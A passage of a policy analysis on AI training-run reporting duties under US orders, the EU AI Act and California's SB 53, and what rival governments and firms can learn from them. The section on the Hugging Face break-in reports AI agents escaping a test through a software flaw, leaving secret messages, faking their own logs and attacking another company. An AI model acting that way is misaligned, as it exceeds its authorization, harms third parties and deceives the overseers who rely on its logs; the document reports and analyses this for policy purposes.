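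| Step | Force | What the government was to learn | What a foreign observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Mandatory | Current and planned training, security, test results, large clusters | The text, and an announcement that companies were reporting |
| Proposed rule, September 2024 | Never took effect | Large runs up to six months ahead | The full proposal, with its estimates of filers and cost |
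| Repeal, January 2025 | Ended the duty | Nothing further under the order | The repeal itself, on the day |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Voluntary | How finished models perform, especially at cyber operations | The text, but not the classified test for which models count |
| Industry accord, September 2026 | "Morally binding" | No regular filings announced | The commitments and the signatories |
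| Incident instruction, October 2026 | "Not optional", penalties unclear | Incidents after they happen | The statement, and companies' own accounts of incidents |
| Advice on liability, November 2026 | Recommendation to agencies | More incidents, if it works | Press reports based on an unnamed official |

Over three years, American reporting moved from planned runs to finished models and then to accidents. Each change may have suited the government's needs at the time, since a model that breaks into computer systems is an urgent problem whatever its training cost. But a rival deciding whether to start a large run needs to know about American plans, and no federal duty to report planned runs has replaced the one Trump repealed.

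### Two ways to read a repeal

On one reading, the repeal shows that an executive order does not commit anyone to keeping it and so can never reassure anyone. Biden's order did not bind his successor, and Trump's party had promised its voters the repeal, so Trump would have found it harder to justify keeping the order than repealing it.

The other reading relies on the repeal having been public. If a government that wants to race tends to cancel reporting duties, a duty that survives a change of government is evidence that the new leaders are not racing. An order that is easy to cancel would be a better test than a duty that is hard to cancel, because new leaders who keep the order have chosen to.

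The earlier example with invented numbers can be extended to show how much this might be worth. After a state passed a reporting law, the rival was left with 180 restrained states and 280 racing ones, and so a 39% chance of restraint. Suppose a new government takes office, and leave aside the possibility that its aims differ from those of the old one. A restrained state keeps the duty with probability 0.9 and a racing state with probability 0.5. If the duty survives, 162 restrained states and 140 racing ones remain:

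chance of restraint after the duty survives = 162 / (162 + 140) ≈ 54%

If the new government cancels it, 18 restrained states and 140 racing ones remain, and the estimate falls to about 11%.

The result depends heavily on the second probability. A racing government has little reason to cancel a duty that takes its companies 330 hours a year and lets it see what they are doing. If it would keep the duty with probability 0.8, the duty's survival raises the estimate only from 39% to 42%. A rival can learn less from a duty's survival when the duty requires less work and is more useful to the government that imposes it.

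There are also few chances to learn whether such an order will last. A president is unlikely to revoke his own order, so its survival during his term is weak evidence that it will last under the next president. Executive Order 14110 went through only one change of president, and the new president revoked it.

The American record gives some support to the idea that a repeal is informative, because Trump followed his repeal of Biden's order with an order about AI dominance. But a rival that concluded in January 2025 that Washington would leave AI companies alone would have been wrong by October 2026, when Trump's officials were demanding incident reports after AI models had started breaking into other people's computers. The repeal was better evidence of Trump's view of Biden's order than of how he would respond to such incidents.

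The second reading also assumes that a rival will notice when a duty ends. That was true of a formal order, which Trump could revoke only by signing another, but it is much less true of the later arrangements. Officials can stop pressing companies for incident reports without announcing it, and the November advice on liability might have stayed secret if nobody had talked to reporters. A foreign government that sees no news about an informal duty cannot tell whether it is still in force.

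### Would a statute last longer?

A president cannot revoke a statute alone. Repeal requires a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. The debate is public and usually slow, so a rival would have months of warning instead of learning of the repeal on inauguration day.

If a reporting law is so hard to repeal that a government would leave it in place whether it was showing restraint or racing, a rival can't infer the government's intentions from the law's survival. But the rival can be more confident that companies will still be filing reports next year. For a rival considering a long delay, that confidence may well be more useful than a clue to the current president's intentions.

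A statute can still weaken in practice. A president can appoint a regulator who asks few questions, and Congress can underfund the office. A later federal law can also override state laws, including California's. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years.

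A House bill introduced on June 25 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which combined incident reporting with independent audits and risk assessments, and placed heavier duties on larger developers. One aim was to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

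By early December there were three more ambitious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Power over release | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
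| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Obernolte not formally on the new version |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | A license before any advanced model is released | Democratic |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal standards; Commerce can block release | Bipartisan, with one Republican |

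The SAFE AI Act would matter most to a rival because it would let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or the resources that go into developing them. Such a limit, unlike a reporting duty, might require a company to shrink or delay a training run. If the limits were public, a foreign government would know roughly how fast American developers were allowed to move, but it would still have to judge whether they were complying.

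Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is its timeline. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other provisions would start only 18 months later. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, those provisions would take effect in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election.

None of the three is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control. Trump still opposed federal AI legislation at the end of September, according to Duball, and his opponents would need many Republican votes to override a veto. A rival deciding today whether to delay a training run would see many American proposals, but no federal statute that would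 keep companies reporting until the delay was over.

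## Who receives the report: the EU as a third party between rivals

A rival has good reason to doubt what the US government says about American AI developers, or what the Chinese government says about Chinese ones, because each government would be vouching for its own side. The European Commission is a third party. Developers anywhere in the world must notify its AI Office of the largest models they offer in Europe, so the office could receive filings from both American and Chinese companies.

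That makes the Commission a possible go-between. Two companies considering a merger sometimes let an outside accountant read both their order books and answer a few agreed questions, so that neither has to show its books to the other. The Commission could in principle do this for Washington and Beijing. It would need the right facts on file and legal permission to answer, and both governments would have to believe it.

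### Which developers have to notify

Article 2 of the AI Act, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market, so the Act can apply to Chinese companies that give away their models' parameters. The Act exempts freely licensed models from some paperwork, unless they are classed as posing systemic risk. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there, according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines.

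Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission may also add a model to the class by deciding that it is equivalent in capability or impact, however little computation was used to train it.

The Commission may need that second power for Chinese models. The law firm Quinn Emanuel questions whether FLOP will remain the main measure, given that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly built its model with limited access to computing power. According to DeepSeek, its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the EU threshold, yet V3 did about as well as leading American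 models on many tests.

The Commission can designate a model like this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It can also designate a model whose developer failed to send a required notice, and fine the developer. Either way, the Commission has to know that the model exists, so designation works much better for a model that anyone can download than for one still in training.

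### What a notice contains

Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission under Article 52, and the notice must include enough information to show that the model meets the test. Under the guidelines, the notice for a model above the threshold should in particular include the developer's estimate of the computation, to two significant figures (2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example), and a description of how the developer arrived at it.

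This is less than the American government asked for in 2023. Under the guidelines, the developer's notice does not have to include where the run is taking place, when it will finish or what the company plans to train next. But the only number it does have to include is probably what a rival would want first.

A developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply test results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission strongly advises it to add the model's architecture, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Safeguards don't help the developer's case, because the Commission regards a risky model as risky even if it has good safeguards. The developer's obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument.

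A rival who read these notifications might learn more about middling models than about frontier ones. A company with a middling model has a reason to write to the Commission at length, arguing that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. A frontier company has no hope of winning that argument, so it can report only its training compute and how it estimated the figure. To learn more, the AI Office has to request the technical documentation that developers must keep.

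### Notice before training begins

Biden's order required companies to report planned training, and the EU notice can also come early, despite its two-week deadline. A developer has to plan a large run and reserve the chips in advance, so the guidelines say it should estimate the total compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer should notify the Commission within two weeks. In the earlier example of a run lasting three and a half months, the AI Office would hear about the run at roughly the time it began. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting compute, including what it uses in later training.

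The legal basis for such an early notice is somewhat uncertain. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market. A developer could argue that it has no obligations to the Commission until release. The Act's preamble supports the opposite reading, because it states that developers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The guidelines adopt that reading, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

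A notice can also go out of date. The Commission treats all versions built from the same main training run as one model, even if the developer sells a later version under a new name, and Article 52 does not require a second notice when the model's total computation grows. A developer could report 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and then use several times as much computation for reinforcement learning over the next year, and the AI Office would still have only the first figure unless it asked for a new one.

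### Models that stay inside the company

A rival may worry most about a model that a developer never sells. The European Commission says in its FAQ that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market at least when the model is essential to a product or service for others in the EU or affects the rights of people there. The EU AI Act does not cover models developed and used solely for scientific research, or AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

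The rule is hard to apply to a company that uses an unreleased model to write its software and run its experiments. The company could say that the model is a research tool, and the Commission could answer that the company's European products depend on it. The words "at least" allow the Commission to extend the rule, but a developer that wanted to avoid a notice would still have an argument.

The rules for counting computation leave a related gap. Developers often use one model to write training text for another. If that text isn't publicly available, they must count the computation used to write it, but not the computation used to train the model that wrote it. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, keeps it private, and uses it to write text for a smaller model. The smaller model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, including the computation used to write the text, and its notice would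 give that figure. If the larger model counted as a research tool, the Commission might never receive a notice about it, although it took nearly seven times as much computation.

A Chinese or American laboratory that offers nothing in Europe does not have to notify the Commission. The Commission could therefore tell either rival something about the other's commercial models, but very little about a secret government program.

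### Enforcement, the list and Chinese developers

For the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and developers discuss how to meet the rules. They are still its first choice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Since August 2, 2026, it has also had formal powers to demand documents, test models, order changes and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the EU market.

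According to the law firm WSGR, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in annual turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can impose fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, as well as for breaking the rules (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer that lied about a training run in reply to such a request would risk a substantial fine, though the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone yet.

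The Commission sent its first formal requests in August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention the size of future training runs. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but would not name them, and said that others had not received any because they were already in close contact with the Commission.

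Article 52 sets no deadline for the public list of systemic-risk models and does not specify what an entry must contain. There is no sign that the Commission had published the list by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, which announced the new powers, mentions a first list of more than 180 signatories to a code on labeling AI-generated content, but no list of models.

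A rival would probably learn little from the published list about models already on sale. A model's name on the list would mean that it had crossed a threshold that 33 models had reached by June 2025, or that the Commission had designated it. A rival would learn something new from an entry for a model still in training, but the developer would almost certainly call that information a trade secret.

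It is also not publicly known whether any Chinese developer has sent a notice. The AI Office has been watching DeepSeek closely over possible government surveillance, military uses and misuse by others, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. That scrutiny doesn't show that DeepSeek has filed anything.

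Chinese companies almost certainly know about the rules. In August, the business news outlet Yicai published *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), which explained the AI Office's powers, including its power to fine foreign developers and have their models taken down. The article also repeated a complaint from Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. A Chinese official who read this might reasonably wonder how much the AI Office knows about American developers.

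### Would Washington or Beijing believe the Commission?

The best argument for using the Commission is that it has less reason than either rival to hide a training run. If it told the Chinese government that no American developer had notified it of a run above a certain size, it would not be describing its own plans. It deals with the same companies and governments on trade, competition and data protection, so a false statement could damage its credibility in many other matters.

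The EU also has sources besides the companies' official answers. People who work with AI developers can report violations confidentially through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. The agency can use those tests to check a company's claims about a model's hacking ability. The tests are a poor way to find out how much computation the model's training used, because a tester cannot see how much data the developer used.

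The AI Office relies heavily on the developer for that figure. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that the office enforces the rules using definitions it has little power over, and that developers partly decide what counts as safe or as enough testing. This makes their answers hard to compare, a particular problem for a go-between meant to compare two rivals. Computation is easier to compare than safety, but developers may choose their own method of estimating it.

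The staff is small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. Virkkunen gave the European Parliament a slightly higher figure of more than 40 in the AI safety unit, out of over 140 in the whole office, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, and the AI Office has asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations", according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. People inside a company would notice an unreported training run much more easily than outsiders would.

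The EU also has its own interests. Virkkunen's job includes promoting Europe's technological sovereignty, and the EU has its own developer to protect, the French company Mistral. Most EU countries are also American allies through NATO. A Chinese official could suspect the Commission of covering for the United States, and an American official could suspect it of using safety rules to slow foreign competitors.

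Europe's treatment of DeepSeek would make the Chinese suspicion worse. In *DeepSeek One Year Later*, Christakis and Raj (2026) describe an unprecedented wave of regulatory scrutiny after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. They say that Europe used its most powerful regulatory tools against DeepSeek, and that by limiting a Chinese competitor it may have made itself more dependent on American AI. They present this as an irony, since the regulators were trying to protect Europeans' data, but the Chinese government might see it as deliberate.

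The Commission would be more convincing if it told Washington that a Chinese developer was holding back from large training runs than if it told Beijing the same about an American one, because its sympathies are closer to Washington and people tend to believe a witness who speaks against his own sympathies. But its known contacts are mostly with American companies, so it probably knows most about the developers for whom Beijing would be least inclined to take its word.

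Even a rival that fully trusted the Commission would have to allow for runs missing from the Commission's files. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the rival was left with 180 restrained states and 280 racing ones after a reporting law passed. Suppose the Commission now confirms that no developer in the state has notified it of a run above an agreed size. A restrained state would get this answer with probability 0.9, but a racing state would still get it with probability 0.6, because its companies could train models for internal use or keep them out of Europe.

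chance of restraint after the Commission's answer = 162 / (162 + 168) ≈ 49%

That is up from 39% but still well below the 74% that followed a checked public filing, because a racing state would find it much easier to keep training runs out of the Commission's files.

### What the law would have to allow

The Article 78 exception for sharing confidential information with foreign regulators, described earlier, applies only "where necessary" and within the terms of international and trade agreements. The article does not mention reassuring a rival government as a reason for sharing, and a developer could fairly argue that "necessary" means necessary for enforcing the Act.

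The exception also covers regulators, who may be the wrong people to receive the report. In China, the natural recipient would be the Cyberspace Administration. In the United States, CAISI tests models but does not regulate companies. In both governments, the officials who decide whether to race probably work elsewhere, and a confidentiality arrangement might stop a regulator from sharing the report with them.

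The Commission already has some room to confirm that it has received a report. On September 7 it told Reuters that OpenAI had filed one about its agents' use of an Austrian wiki as a message board, though a Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the incident two days earlier. Confirming a training run that a company wants to keep secret would go further.

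A developer could also consent to the Commission sharing its Article 52 notice. In merger cases, companies routinely sign waivers so that the Commission can discuss their confidential documents with American authorities. A similar waiver here might not require a change in the law. A rival could also learn something from a company's refusal to sign.

To confirm anything without the developer's consent, the Commission would probably need amendments like these:

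| Change in the law | What the Commission could then confirm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make reassurance a permitted reason for sharing under Article 78, with officials outside regulatory bodies too | Whether a developer has notified a run above an agreed size | Each foreign government would have to keep the answer confidential |
| Require the public list to give a range for each model's training computation | Roughly how large the notified runs were, to everyone at once | Developers would call even a range a trade secret |
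| Require new notices as the total grows, and notices for all large internal models | That its figures are current and cover unreleased models | Companies could keep those models outside the EU's reach |
| Let the AI Office inspect chip and electricity records | That a developer's figure matches independent evidence | Most of the data centers are in the United States and China |

EU legislators can amend the Act fairly quickly. The Commission proposed a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus, on November 19, 2025, and its published text of the law included them by July 27, 2026. But that package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, so a rival would also have to consider that the next one might loosen the duty to notify.

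The EU can make the first two changes itself, but the last two depend on the US and Chinese governments, which the Commission would be trying to reassure. EU officials have no authority to enter a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia, and a company with no business in Europe can ignore their requests. Both governments would have to order their own developers to file reports with the Commission and admit European inspectors.

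## What becomes public: California's law and what competing firms learn from it

The European Commission keeps developers' notices confidential, so rivals cannot read them. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires the largest AI companies to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. It also covers a kind of rival that the EU example left out, American companies that compete with each other under the same state officials. These companies have less reason than a foreign government to distrust California, so a reporting law should reassure them more easily.

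### Who sees what under SB 53

California requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten topics, including the capabilities that could make a model catastrophic, the safeguards the company would then apply, and how it protects the parameters of unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

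When the company releases a model, it must publish the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It must also summarize its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved. The company doesn't have to give the amount of training computation, the number of chips or the date when training began.

The bill set no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so two companies could comply with reports that nobody can usefully compare.

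| Document | Deadline | Readers | What it could reveal about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yearly review; 30 days after a material change | Everyone | Policies, but no required dates or sizes of runs |
| Report on a new model | Release of the model | Everyone | When the model came out, but not when training began |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | State emergency officials who need to know | Possibly that an unreleased model exists |
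| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | State emergency officials, who may pass it to other authorities | Possibly that something went wrong with a model still in development |
| State summary of incidents | Yearly from January 2027 | The legislature and governor, and normally the public | Anonymized totals |
| Notice that training has started | None | Nobody | Nothing |

Under California's law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" and takes on legal duties as soon as it begins a training run in which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. It is odd, then, that the law does not require the company to tell anyone the run has begun.

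A company that redacts a public document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A competitor can therefore tell roughly what is missing, but it can't treat a redaction as a sign that the company is hiding a safety problem, since cautious companies also redact to protect trade secrets.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of a company's models or how the company manages them. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews too. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies if a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own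 framework.

Officials would probably learn of most violations only from insiders. SB 53 bars companies from punishing employees who work on the risk of safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. It does not protect them if they tell a competitor. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish information about what these employees report, but only in anonymized, combined form.

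### The first year and the Hugging Face break-in

The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The public broadcaster KQED reported that OpenAI had told them to hack, but that nobody had told them to break into another company's servers.

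The agents used a software flaw to reach the internet, left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test. Even if the incident had qualified for reporting, a duty that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have begun only after the intrusion had ended.

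At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, none of which the break-in caused. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Agents that fake their own logs seem fairly close to that. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. A stricter regulator could have argued that OpenAI had to report, and OpenAI could have answered that the agents had not made a catastrophe materially more likely.

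Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." If she could not tell seven months after the law took effect, a competing company had little chance of finding out.

Most of what competitors learned about the break-in came from OpenAI and from investigators it let in, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The investigators covered the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their report was therefore much more informative about the agents than about OpenAI's management, and a competitor deciding whether to trust OpenAI's caution would have wanted to know about both.

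California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Lawsuits often make internal documents public, so competitors may eventually learn more from this suit than from the reporting law.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required yearly outside audits of safety practices. Those audits might have given competitors more reason to trust each other's frameworks, whether or not they would have prevented the attack.

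*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organization GovAI, uses the break-in to show gaps in reporting laws. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The brief recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of serious cases and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

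If California adopted the recommendation on training, officials might sometimes learn about a large run while it was still going on, but only if there had been an accident.

In their November assessment for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues are more favorable. They call the law a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policies, but they want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the right level of detail in safety frameworks as an open question. Since finishing work on the report, one contributor has joined the state office that receives the filings, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field, but a foreign reader might wonder how independent the assessment is.

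California's first yearly summary of incidents could easily mislead a rival. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents acted without authorization. If none of these incidents met the state's reporting threshold, the official count for the year could be close to zero.

### When a rule can stand in for the reports

A trucking company can obey the limit on driving hours without seeing its competitors' logbooks, as long as it believes that inspectors check everyone's. Competing AI developers could in principle trust a shared rule in the same way.

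Suppose companies A and B are each ready to start a large training run. The table gives their expected profits in billions of dollars, with A's first. The figures are invented.

| | B waits | B starts |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A starts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A earns 4 by starting and 3 by waiting. If B starts, A earns 2 by starting and 1 by waiting. So A starts no matter what B does, and B reasons the same way, even though both would earn more if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that B was waiting would not change A's choice, because A would still earn more by starting.

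Now suppose that a law forbids the run, and that the regulator catches half of the companies that start anyway and fines each of them $3 billion. A company that starts then faces an average fine of $1.5 billion. If B waits, A would earn $2.5 billion by starting and $3 billion by waiting. If B starts, A would earn $0.5 billion by starting and $1 billion by waiting. Both companies therefore wait without reading each other's filings, as long as they believe the regulator is likely enough to catch a company that cheats.

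SB 53 doesn't change the table in this way, because it sets no limit on training. Even if starting a training run did break the law, a $1 million fine would reduce a $4 billion profit to $3.999 billion.

Reports are more useful when companies are worried about the danger. Suppose the risk of an accident cancels the advantage of being first, so a company that starts now earns only 2, whether or not the other company waits. Waiting earns 3 if the other company also waits and 1 if it doesn't, so A should wait if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to wait. Evidence that raised A's estimate from 40% to 60% would change its decision from starting to waiting.

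In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as being in the first situation. Some later statements from people in the industry fit the second better. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, argues that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

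The companies can't simply agree among themselves to limit training, because antitrust law restricts competitors from jointly limiting what they produce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A law that limited everyone's training would avoid much of the problem. Without one, each company can only announce what it is doing and hope the others believe it.

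### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him giving two main reasons: to protect the model's parameters better and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

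He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so the same delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

The effect on what AI can do may be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The number is presumably so small mainly because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining waits.

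Lifland thinks another of Anthropic's measures could do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, the waits would delay one major automation milestone by about two weeks and another by about four. But it is even harder for competitors to observe which model a company uses for its own research than to observe a large training run.

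A competitor also has to consider whether the announcement describes a real sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the announcement could be entirely true even though Anthropic gave up very little. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a pause that was only a cover for racing ahead.

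California's ban on false statements gives that answer some support. Amodei's announcement is arguably a statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk, so an invented delay might break the law, and a safety employee could report it to the attorney general with legal protection. The fine would be trivial for a company that had just raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*) in the largest initial public offering on record. But Anthropic's shares had been trading for 11 days when Amodei spoke, and shareholders can sue over false statements that affect a company's share price, which could cost Anthropic far more than $1 million.

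The announcement is somewhat more credible than it would be without these laws, because they can penalize Anthropic for an outright lie. They do much less to deter a true statement that makes an ordinary gap between training runs look like restraint.

OpenAI's pause earlier in the year was no easier to confirm. According to Axios, chief executive Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

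### Could OpenAI or a Chinese developer confirm it?

None of the reports that Anthropic must publish under SB 53 would confirm the delay. When Anthropic releases the model, it will have to give the release date. A competitor could use that date to guess roughly when pretraining took place, but still wouldn't know when Anthropic had originally meant to begin. The confidential summaries of risk from internal use won't help state officials much either, because Anthropic can't use the model internally before it exists. A delay also gives Anthropic no incident to report.

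Other reporting duties come closer to revealing the delay. Under the rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, Anthropic would have had to notify officials of the November run up to six months ahead. Officials could have learned the original date and later the new one by asking follow-up questions about Anthropic's plans, so they could probably have confirmed the delay. OpenAI could not have, because Anthropic's answers would have been confidential. The EU might learn of the run around the time it starts in January, but not that Anthropic had planned it for November.

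SB 53 offers companies one way to make a promise of restraint more binding. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next generation of models. If Anthropic put that standard in its safety framework, starting training before meeting it would violate the framework and expose the company to a penalty. If it later weakened the standard, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could then hold Anthropic to a written rule and would learn within a month if the rule had changed, but it still could not see whether pretraining had begun.

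An evaluator with inside access to a company can read commercially sensitive details and publish only a conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not share everything publicly because some information, such as details of computation and training, is commercially sensitive. METR might confirm, for instance, that Anthropic had not started pretraining before January, without giving the size of the run.

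In his September essay, Amodei calls such embedded evaluators the key step in making promises about pace verifiable. They can also catch problems before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. SB 53's report on a new model comes as late as those tests do.

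METR has ties to both companies. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, and METR is among the assessors Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. If both companies allowed it, METR could still answer the same few questions about each of them. But no law requires them to allow it, and the limits OpenAI placed on the Hugging Face investigation show how much a company can restrict an outsider it has invited in.

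The two companies have also begun to publish a measure of progress directly. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released a graph of the company's pretraining loss over time. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Researchers often convert it to perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2, in the usual units, gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.8, it would be choosing among about six.

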